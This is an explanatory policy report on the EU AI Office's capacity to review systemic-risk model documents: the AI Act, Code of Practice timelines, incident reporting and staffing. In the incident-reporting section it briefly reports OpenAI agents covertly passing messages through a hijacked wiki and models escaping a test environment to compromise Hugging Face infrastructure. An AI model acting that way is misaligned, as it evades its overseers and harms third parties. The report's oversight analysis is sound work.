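# Can the EU AI Office Review What Developers of Systemic-Risk AI Models Send It?

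## The AI Office, the rules and the meaning of review capacity

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models on the European Union's market. Its powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) adopted in 2024. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, which many of those products are built on, as Marcelin explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service. If the Office misjudges a developer's account of a model's dangers, no national regulator can enforce those rules in its place.

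### Which models the rules cover

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many products. Marcelin gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

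Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. Its *General FAQ* summarises the guidelines, under which a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, takes about that much computation. A model above this threshold may still fall outside the rules if it is narrow, and a versatile model below it may qualify.

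The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops or commissions a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few adaptations use nearly that much.

Within this large class, the Act singles out a small group, the systemic-risk models, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. The concern is that they could cause large-scale harm, which could spread through every product that contains them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists such harms, among them cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, models that escape human control, and incidents involving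 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, sets out two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the model's training passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The second is for the Commission to designate it, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

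The 10^25 figure creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest. The provider may argue that its model used that much computing power but still lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission has to accept or reject the argument. The underlying test is also relative, because a model that once matched the most advanced models may fall behind as they improve. The Office therefore needs some expertise in capabilities before it reviews any risk reports. An official who could only count operations could not properly answer a provider's rebuttal or spot a dangerous model whose training stayed below the threshold.

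### What the law asks of providers

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, covers every general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties, unless the models are systemic-risk models.

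For systemic-risk models, *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, adds four more. Providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against cyberattack.

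Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art and mitigation of systemic risks, but it does not specify particular tests, a passing score or how much risk may remain. The provider therefore first judges whether its evaluation and mitigation are adequate, and the Office then has to decide whether that judgement is sound. Most of the doubts about the Office's capacity arise because this is much harder than checking that a form is complete.

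### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. The Commission created it by a decision of January 2024 within the digital department, DG CONNECT, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal processes. Article 3 of the Act makes every mention of the AI Office a reference to the Commission, so legally the Commission demands documents from a provider or fines it. The Office's staff do the work, but they cannot set their own budget or create their own posts.

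The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

The AI Office also has two advisers, one for international affairs and one for science. The Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems. The Commission announced his appointment just before its enforcement powers began.

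As its units' names suggest, much of the Office works to promote AI research, innovation and adoption in Europe. Two units are mainly responsible for reviewing systemic-risk models. AI Safety identifies the systemic risks of very capable models. Regulation and Compliance coordinates the application of the Act across the EU and contributes to investigations and sanctions, according to EUbusiness. Together they had 72 of the Office's 145 staff in July 2026, according to figures a Commission official gave to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fewer than 72 are available to read risk reports, because the compliance unit covers the whole Act, not just the rules for models.

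### Three dates, and a year without powers

Providers' duties started a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the same date.

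Because of the 2027 date, a popular model released in July 2025 can go two years without meeting the rules, while a successor released a month later had to meet them at once. The problem shrinks as providers retire their older models.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* made this point while lawmakers were still negotiating the text.

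Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Office could receive documents, read them and ask questions. Providers had to notify it of systemic-risk models, and Article 53 already obliged them to cooperate with the Commission. But the Office could not force a company to comply if it delayed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Office could not make formal requests for information, require access to models, order recalls or impose fines until August 2026.

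During the year, the Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed with providers how they assess and limit risk. The Commission was also lenient towards companies that had signed the voluntary Code of Practice. It would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission at first denied that this grace period existed, although internal documents and private meetings confirmed it as an incentive to sign. The Commission's own FAQ describes the leniency openly.

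The arrangement probably helped the Office, since its staff worked with real risk documents before any legal case depended on them. It is weaker evidence of how the staff would handle an uncooperative company.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* keeps dialogue as the "first tool of choice" even with the formal powers in force, and reserves those powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. On 24 August 2026, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional Article 55 questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who acts as a representative of model providers, describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative.

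### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 leaves much open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives providers some idea of what will satisfy the Commission. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to systemic-risk models. A company that follows the safety chapter sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models, and a Model Report, which explains how it applied the Framework to a particular model.

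The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove compliance. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. This status is weaker than the "presumption of conformity", which the Act reserves for companies that follow a harmonised European standard. The Code serves providers only until such a standard exists.

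Signing the Code does make supervision more predictable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep the Code's commitments. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office starts out knowing less about what it does. Each provider that doesn't sign is therefore likely to take up more of the Office's staff time than one that does.

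In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, a choice it announced in July 2025, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must therefore show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. For the review of risk reports, xAI is in the same position as the full signatories.

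Meta is not on the list. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a statement quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act, even though it refused to sign the Code. The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and the September 2026 list still did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

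The number of signatories, 21, is a poor guide to how many risk reports the Office will receive. The Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to a small number of providers, and many signatories are smaller or more specialised firms. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, so the Office has to be ready to supervise a major developer without relying on the Code.

### Five parts of review capacity

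Review capacity is the Office's ability to check whether a provider's account of a model's risks is right, and to act if it is not. It depends on people, skill, access, time and legal authority.

The Office needs enough people to read submissions closely on top of its other work. It also needs skill, because a risk report can mislead in ways that only a specialist would notice. For example, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the testers did not try very hard to draw it out. Access determines whether reviewers see a provider's summary of its tests, the full results, or the model itself. Time matters because a correct finding is much less useful if it arrives after millions of people have used the model, or after the provider has replaced it. Legal authority includes the power to compel answers and order changes, and the ability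 to defend a decision in court. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A surplus of one of these does little to make up for a lack of another. A skilled evaluator without access to the model can check a report for contradictions and gaps but cannot repeat the tests. A large team of lawyers cannot properly review a biology evaluation that none of them understands. The legal powers have been in force since August 2026, so a review is now more likely to fail because of one of the other four.

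A provider sends the Office what amounts to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are acceptable. The provider usually designs the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and a capable company can write persuasively about weak testing. Can the Office recognize an unsound safety case even when it is well written?

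## What providers must send, and when

Under the AI Act, the AI Office should learn of a systemic-risk model before its provider finishes training it. The documents about the model's dangers arrive later, most of them on a timetable set by the voluntary Code of Practice. The Act sets a deadline in weeks for only one of the documents below, the notification.

### The notification

Article 52(1) of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 training operations or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, so the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers, expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify then if the estimate passes the threshold. A company whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep counting, because later training adds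 to the total.

The notification can be very short. It must give the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explain how the provider calculated it, but it need not describe what the model can do. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, and a new threshold would change which companies have to notify.

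A provider that contests the classification under Article 52(2) has to send much more with its notification. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details of the architecture, training data and training techniques. The burden of proof lies with the provider. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The provider's duties continue unless and until the Commission informs it that the argument has been accepted. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

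When the Commission has itself designated a model as posing systemic risk, Article 52(5) allows the provider to request a reassessment once six months have passed. The request must give detailed and objective reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### The Framework

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets the timetable for signatories after they notify the Commission. A signatory must confirm its Framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, which means getting the approvals its own governance rules require. It then has five business days to show the Office the full, unredacted text (Measure 1.4). The Code bases this commitment on Articles 55(1) and 56(5) of the Act.

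The test for acceptable risk is the part of the Framework that matters most to a reviewer. For each main systemic risk, the provider defines measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Because providers choose their own tiers, two of them can set different limits on acceptable risk, and the Office has to judge each limit as well as whether the model has exceeded it.

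Providers must also state in the Framework who in the company is responsible for risk. Signatories were apparently unsure how to follow this part of the Code, since the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for it. The report distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

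At least every 12 months after release, the signatory assesses whether it has followed its Framework and whether the Framework is still adequate. A serious incident can bring the assessment forward. If the Framework changes, the signatory must send the new version within five business days of confirming it. Measure 1.4 does not require the signatory to send the assessment itself, even though the assessment must record any time the signatory broke its own rules. A reviewer who wants to see the assessment will probably have to ask for it.

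### The Model Report

The Model Report is the safety case for a particular model. Samwald and colleagues set out its contents in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. The report is based on the same two articles of the Act as the Framework.

The Model Report starts with the model itself (Measure 7.1). The provider describes the model's architecture, training, expected uses and available versions, and any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The provider also explains how it intends the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse, and supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

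The provider must justify its decision to proceed (Measure 7.2), explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and what safety margin remains. The margin allows for mistakes, such as tests that did not reveal everything the model can do. The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. The list of conditions may be the most useful part of the report, because the provider commits in advance to what would prove it wrong.

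Measure 7.3 covers the risk analysis and the safeguards. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must add any others it identifies. For each risk, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as loose as the word "moderate" or as exact as a percentage range with a sum in euros. The report also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model, meaning one from which testers have tried hard to draw out every capability.

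The provider's report includes all evaluation results relevant to these risks, along with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods. It also describes the access and resources the testers had. A reviewer can compare these with the Code's guidance, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

For each relevant evaluation, the provider includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Because the samples are random, the provider cannot pick flattering ones. But if a model misbehaves in one test run out of 20, five random samples will miss the problem about 77% of the time. The Office can ask for a larger set, and probably should for any evaluation that matters to the conclusion.

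The provider describes every safety measure it has put in place and the limits of each. It names the attackers its security should withstand and explains any departure from the Code's list of security measures. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the Office some notice of what it will have to review next.

Measure 7.4 also requires the provider to attach any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The Code normally requires evaluation by outsiders who don't depend on the company financially or managerially. A provider can go without this if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then count the missing tests as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

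Qualified evaluators may be hard to find. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop the AI Office held on what should count as qualified and independent. The Commission plans to make allowances in its enforcement because the field is still developing. The Office may therefore receive reports that follow the Code but contain no outside evidence.

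The last part, under Measure 7.5, covers changes that affect more than the model itself, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper, or written reasoning that humans find harder to follow. A later section discusses whether a reviewer can tell a sound report from a weak one by reading them.

### Small firms and similar models

Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may give less detail in the Model Report where their size requires it. They can also ask the Office for help with outside evaluation.

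A much larger concession applies to any signatory whose model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing model, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk. It must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, find that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. Small capability gains that add no material risk don't count against the new model.

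A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the signatory also doesn't have to send six-monthly report updates. The signatory still sends a Model Report explaining why it thinks the comparison holds.

The choice of reference model deserves a reviewer's attention. The Code allows two kinds. The first is a model that has been through the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the Office has received. The second is a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Office may never have seen a risk report on a model of the second kind, so the new report would rely on an older judgement that perhaps nobody outside the company has checked. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has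 six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### Release without approval

Measure 7.7 requires the signatory to give the Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, so the report can arrive on release day. The signatory may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report has to contain only the reasons for proceeding and the wider changes to the risk landscape, so for about three weeks the Office may have the company's conclusion without the test results behind it. The Code permits redactions in the Model Report only where national security laws require them.

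The Code does not require the Office to approve a model before release. Under Measure 4.2, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable and may go ahead only if it finds that they are. By release, the Office has the notification, perhaps from months earlier, and should have had the Framework for at least a week. The European Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training, partly so that models can reach the market on time. A provider that cooperates in this way may hear the Office's objections before launch, but the Code does not oblige it to share a draft of the report.

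Suppose a reviewer discovers, a month after release, that the provider ran its biology tests on a version of the model that refused most of the questions. The low scores are then weak evidence of the model's capabilities in biology. The reviewer can ask for more samples and for the detailed evaluation records that signatories must keep under Measure 10.1. If the fault materially undermines the reasons for proceeding, the signatory has to reassess the risks and update the report. If the risks are unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The Commission can also use its formal powers, described in the section on opening a case.

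All of this happens while people are using the model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can add a safeguard or switch the model off, which protects everyone from then on. But if the provider has published the model's parameters, it cannot take back the copies people have already downloaded. A late review of those models may achieve very little, so the Office has good reason to read the reports on them first.

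### Updates to the report

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. An upgrade therefore normally leads to a new version of the Model Report, with a log of what changed, rather than a second notification.

Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for proceeding have been materially undermined. Examples include new capabilities, a new way of using the model, a serious incident, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. The update should follow within a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. For its most capable models, the signatory must send an updated report at least every six months. It may skip an update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it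 within a month.

The rule is stricter for deliberate upgrades: the signatory must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the upgrade. It then has five business days from confirming the update to send the report, or longer if it uses the 15-day extension. The Office can therefore receive the report several days after customers have started using the upgrade.

### Serious incidents

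Samwald and colleagues turn the duty in Article 55(1)(c) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines for signatories:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or an escape by the model itself;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

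The time limit runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The company can send its analysis of the causes later. It sends further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

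The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal wrote in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Its absence is a small flaw, but tiresome for officials who have to piece together several reports on the same event.

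Deciding whether an event counts as a serious incident has proved harder than filling in the form. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts, which outside researchers found. The Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not disclose when OpenAI sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It was also unclear which deadline applied, if any, because nobody had shown measurable harm and the Code has no deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing damage. In another case, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report.

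It is unclear whether providers must report incidents involving models they never release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one in future cases. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, and The Next Web points out that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. The Commission's guidelines count the training period as part of a model's life, which strengthens the case for a reporting duty if the company later releases the model, but does much less if it never does. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were still disputing the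 Act's reach in October.

The Office can also learn of problems from sources other than providers. According to Mätzler, it has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems.

### Providers that have not signed

A provider that has not signed the Code must still send the Office the notification and the incident reports, because the Act requires them. It does not have to send a Framework or a Model Report in the Code's form. Instead, it sends a report on its own compliance measures, based on Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The European Commission sets no date or fixed format for this report. The Code's incident deadlines do not apply either, so a company such as Meta only has to report incidents without "undue delay". The Office may have to establish whether such a provider is late before it can dispute the contents of a report.

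### Submission, secrecy and the public summary

The European Commission requires providers to send all these documents through EU SEND, a platform for exchanging files securely with the Commission, and supplies technical guidance. A provider based outside the EU can submit through its authorised representative.

Companies send other records only when the Office asks for them. These include the technical documentation that Article 53 requires for every general-purpose model. The transparency chapter of the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires the Office to state the legal basis and purpose of such a request and to ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time. A reviewer therefore needs a fairly clear idea of what is missing before asking for it.

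Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential, to protect trade secrets and public security. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Model Report summary outlines the results and the safeguards. Signatories can leave out anything that is commercially sensitive or would help someone defeat a safeguard. They need not publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model, and the Code sets no date for publication.

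There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a full report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons could be dangerous. But it also removes a check that the Office could use. An outside scientist who reads the summary may be unable to point out mistakes, because they are most likely to show in the sample answers and elicitation methods, which the summary may leave out.

### One provider's year

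Halden, a company invented for this example, has signed the Code and is too large for the small-firm concessions. In 2027 it trains its first systemic-risk model and keeps the parameters on its own servers. It notifies the Commission on the last permitted day, never uses the 15-day extension and has one serious incident. The dates do not account for public holidays.

| What happens at Halden | Document due | Latest date |
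|---|---|---|
| 4 January: estimates that training will take 4.0 × 10^25 operations | Notification | 18 January |
| 15 February: confirms its Framework, on the last permitted day | Framework | 22 February |
| 6 April: releases the model | Model Report | 6 April |
| 2 July: confirms an updated report; 6 July: releases an upgrade that lets the model control a web browser | Updated Model Report | 9 July |
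| 15 September: learns that the model played a part in a serious breach of a customer's network | Initial incident report | 20 September |
| 1 October: confirms an updated report, because the breach undermined its reasons for proceeding | Updated Model Report | 8 October |
| 18 October: has still not resolved the incident | Intermediate incident report | 18 October |
| 5 November: confirms an updated report; 9 November: releases a more capable version | Updated Model Report | 12 November |
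| 29 October: resolves the incident | Final incident report | 28 December |

Halden must make nine submissions for a single model, and four of them are full or updated Model Reports. Customers can use the browser upgrade three days before the report on it is due. In the autumn, the Office has to follow the breach while it reads two new versions of the risk analysis, the second describing a more capable model than the first. The effect on staffing depends on how many providers have a year like this, which a later section estimates.

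The table leaves out some dates. If Halden sends the November update on the last permitted day and then changes nothing that would require another, the next update is due by 12 May 2028 under the six-monthly rule, unless an exemption applies. Halden must also assess its Framework by 6 April 2028, and may well have to do so sooner because of the breach. If Halden had not signed the Code, 18 January would be the only fixed date in the table.

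## Who works there: staff numbers, skills and hiring

A Model Report like Halden's goes mainly to the AI Safety unit, which has about 40 people. The slightly smaller Regulation and Compliance unit handles the legal side. Neither unit can spend all its time on such reports, because the Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

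### How many people work there

The Commission planned for 140 staff when it announced the Office in May 2024. Kroet (2024) reported that it still had to recruit about 80 of them, so the Office started with roughly 60. According to Transformer, the Office had more than 125 staff by autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160. In July 2026 it had 145, according to the official who spoke to Soares. Either the Office recruited fewer people than it intended, or departures offset some of the hiring.

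The Office therefore took about two years to reach its original target. It grew by nearly 40 people a year on average, but by fewer than 20 between autumn 2025 and July 2026. The European Commission's web page is a poor guide to this growth, because in May 2026 it still gave the total as more than 125, even after an update that month added news of a political agreement.

Published figures for the AI Safety unit conflict. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the unit had more than 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. In late September, The New York Times reported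 about 40 in the AI Safety unit, in an article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The combined size of the two units is clearer. The official cited by Soares put it at 72 staff, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put it at 71 at about the same time. About 40 more jobs should follow in 2027 according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), or 38 according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026).

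| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 | Whole Office, as planned | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| 2026, before August | More than 40 | AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 145 | Whole Office | Soares |
| July 2026 | 72 | AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance together | Soares |
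| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Unit evaluating the most advanced models | The Next Web |
| About 1 August 2026 | 71 | AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance together | Politis |
| Late September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety unit | New York Times, in Uuk |
| During 2027 | 38 to 40 | Further jobs, if the budget allows | McNeil; European Commission |

One arrival or departure would explain the difference between 71 and 72, but the gap between 36 and more than 40 is harder to explain. Several people may have left the AI Safety unit before the end of July, or the lower figure may omit some group, such as administrators or staff on loan from national governments. If either figure is right, Regulation and Compliance has between 30 and 36 people.

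### The jobs planned for 2027

Two days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, McNeil reported that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 people "who will begin monitoring AI companies". The Commission had not yet hired them. It was accepting applications until 8 September and expects to fill the jobs over the course of 2027. The recruitment depends on the 2027 budget and on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop it.

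The number 38 probably comes from the Digital Omnibus. In its November 2025 proposal, available from the Council of the EU, the Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It planned to find 15 among existing staff and recruit the other 38. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* overstated the growth by reporting all 53 as additional hires.

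These new tasks mostly concern AI systems rather than the models inside them. The Office now supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. This can involve inspecting training data and source code, handling complaints and investigating incidents. In the proposal, the Commission said its current staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision".

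In November 2025 the Commission's official position was that it had enough staff to supervise general-purpose models, and it justified the 38 new posts by other work. If it follows the proposal closely, the review of Model Reports may gain very little from those posts. The review could even lose people, because some of the 15 redeployed staff might be taken from it. The proposal mentions lawyers, officials, and IT and administrative staff, so any loss would probably affect legal work more than technical work.

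The job advertisement is more encouraging, because the European Commission intends most of the recruits for the two units that review systemic-risk models, and the technologists' duties include evaluating general-purpose models. An evaluator who tests a chatbot also learns something about the model it runs on, and the Commission expects each kind of evaluation to help with the other.

If all 40 recruits join the two units and nobody leaves, the combined staff will rise from 71 to about 111, still short of the 200 that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for. To reach 111 in a year, the Office would have to grow at its average rate since 2024, which is about twice its recent pace, and replace anyone who leaves.

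The salaries are a small expense by the standards of the companies the Office supervises. The proposal sets aside €4.858 million in 2027 for 48 contract staff and national experts on loan, or about €101,000 each. At that rate, 38 people would cost less than €4 million a year.

### What the staff know

Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the AI Safety unit's staff, who number just over 40, have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. "Most" could mean anything from just over 20 people to nearly all of them. She was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish member, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after revelations about Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. His question may partly explain her emphasis on cybersecurity.

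It still matters, because cyber offence is only one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A security expert can tell whether a provider gave its model realistic hacking tasks, but may not notice that a biology test left out the hardest steps in making a pathogen. Virkkunen also pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. This support is useful, but it covers the risk on which the Office already seems to have the most expertise. For biology and loss of control, the Office depends more on its own specialists and on the outside experts discussed in a later section.

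The Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer, which also names some of the AI Safety unit's early staff. Jan Brauner, the first to join, came from the University of Oxford and RAND, an American research institute. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. These are good backgrounds for reviewing a Model Report, because someone who has worked at a developer may know how its teams make decisions, and people who have run evaluations know how they go wrong. But three people are too few to judge the whole unit by, and the New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs for enforcement.

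The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head for about a year and a half. In June 2024, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* reported that the Commission expected to announce an appointment that summer at the earliest. The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, 2025). The unit had no permanent head when the Commission published the Code of Practice, or when providers' duties began. Delescluse had less than eight months to prepare for enforcement. The post of Lead Scientific Adviser stayed empty even longer, until the summer of 2026.

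Delescluse has two decades of experience in digital policy, but critics had hoped for a scientist. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that both posts were still vacant more than 100 days into the Office's existence. It pointed out that the American AI safety institute had made the researcher Paul Christiano its head of AI safety within a similar period.

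The Commission's choice of a policy official to head the unit can be defended, because a policy official may be better than a researcher at securing staff posts, getting decisions through a large bureaucracy and working with its lawyers. But the head also decides which reports deserve a closer look and whether an evaluator's objection is serious enough to pursue. A head without a research background needs advice from senior scientists on those decisions, which made the long vacancy for the scientific adviser more harmful.

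AI Safety has about 40 people and Regulation and Compliance has between 30 and 36, so the numbers of technologists and lawyers look roughly balanced. The split is approximate because some AI Safety staff are not technical. New hiring could change the balance. The European Commission is looking for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but does not give the number of each.

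The advertisement lists ten kinds of expertise for technologists, including model evaluation, AI security, computing infrastructure and individual risk areas such as biological weapons and loss of control. It requires legal officers to have at least two or three years of relevant experience, depending on their degree, but sets no such minimum for technologists. This lets the Office hire young researchers, who do much of the best work in AI safety, but the Office could also end up with few people experienced enough to challenge a developer's senior scientists.

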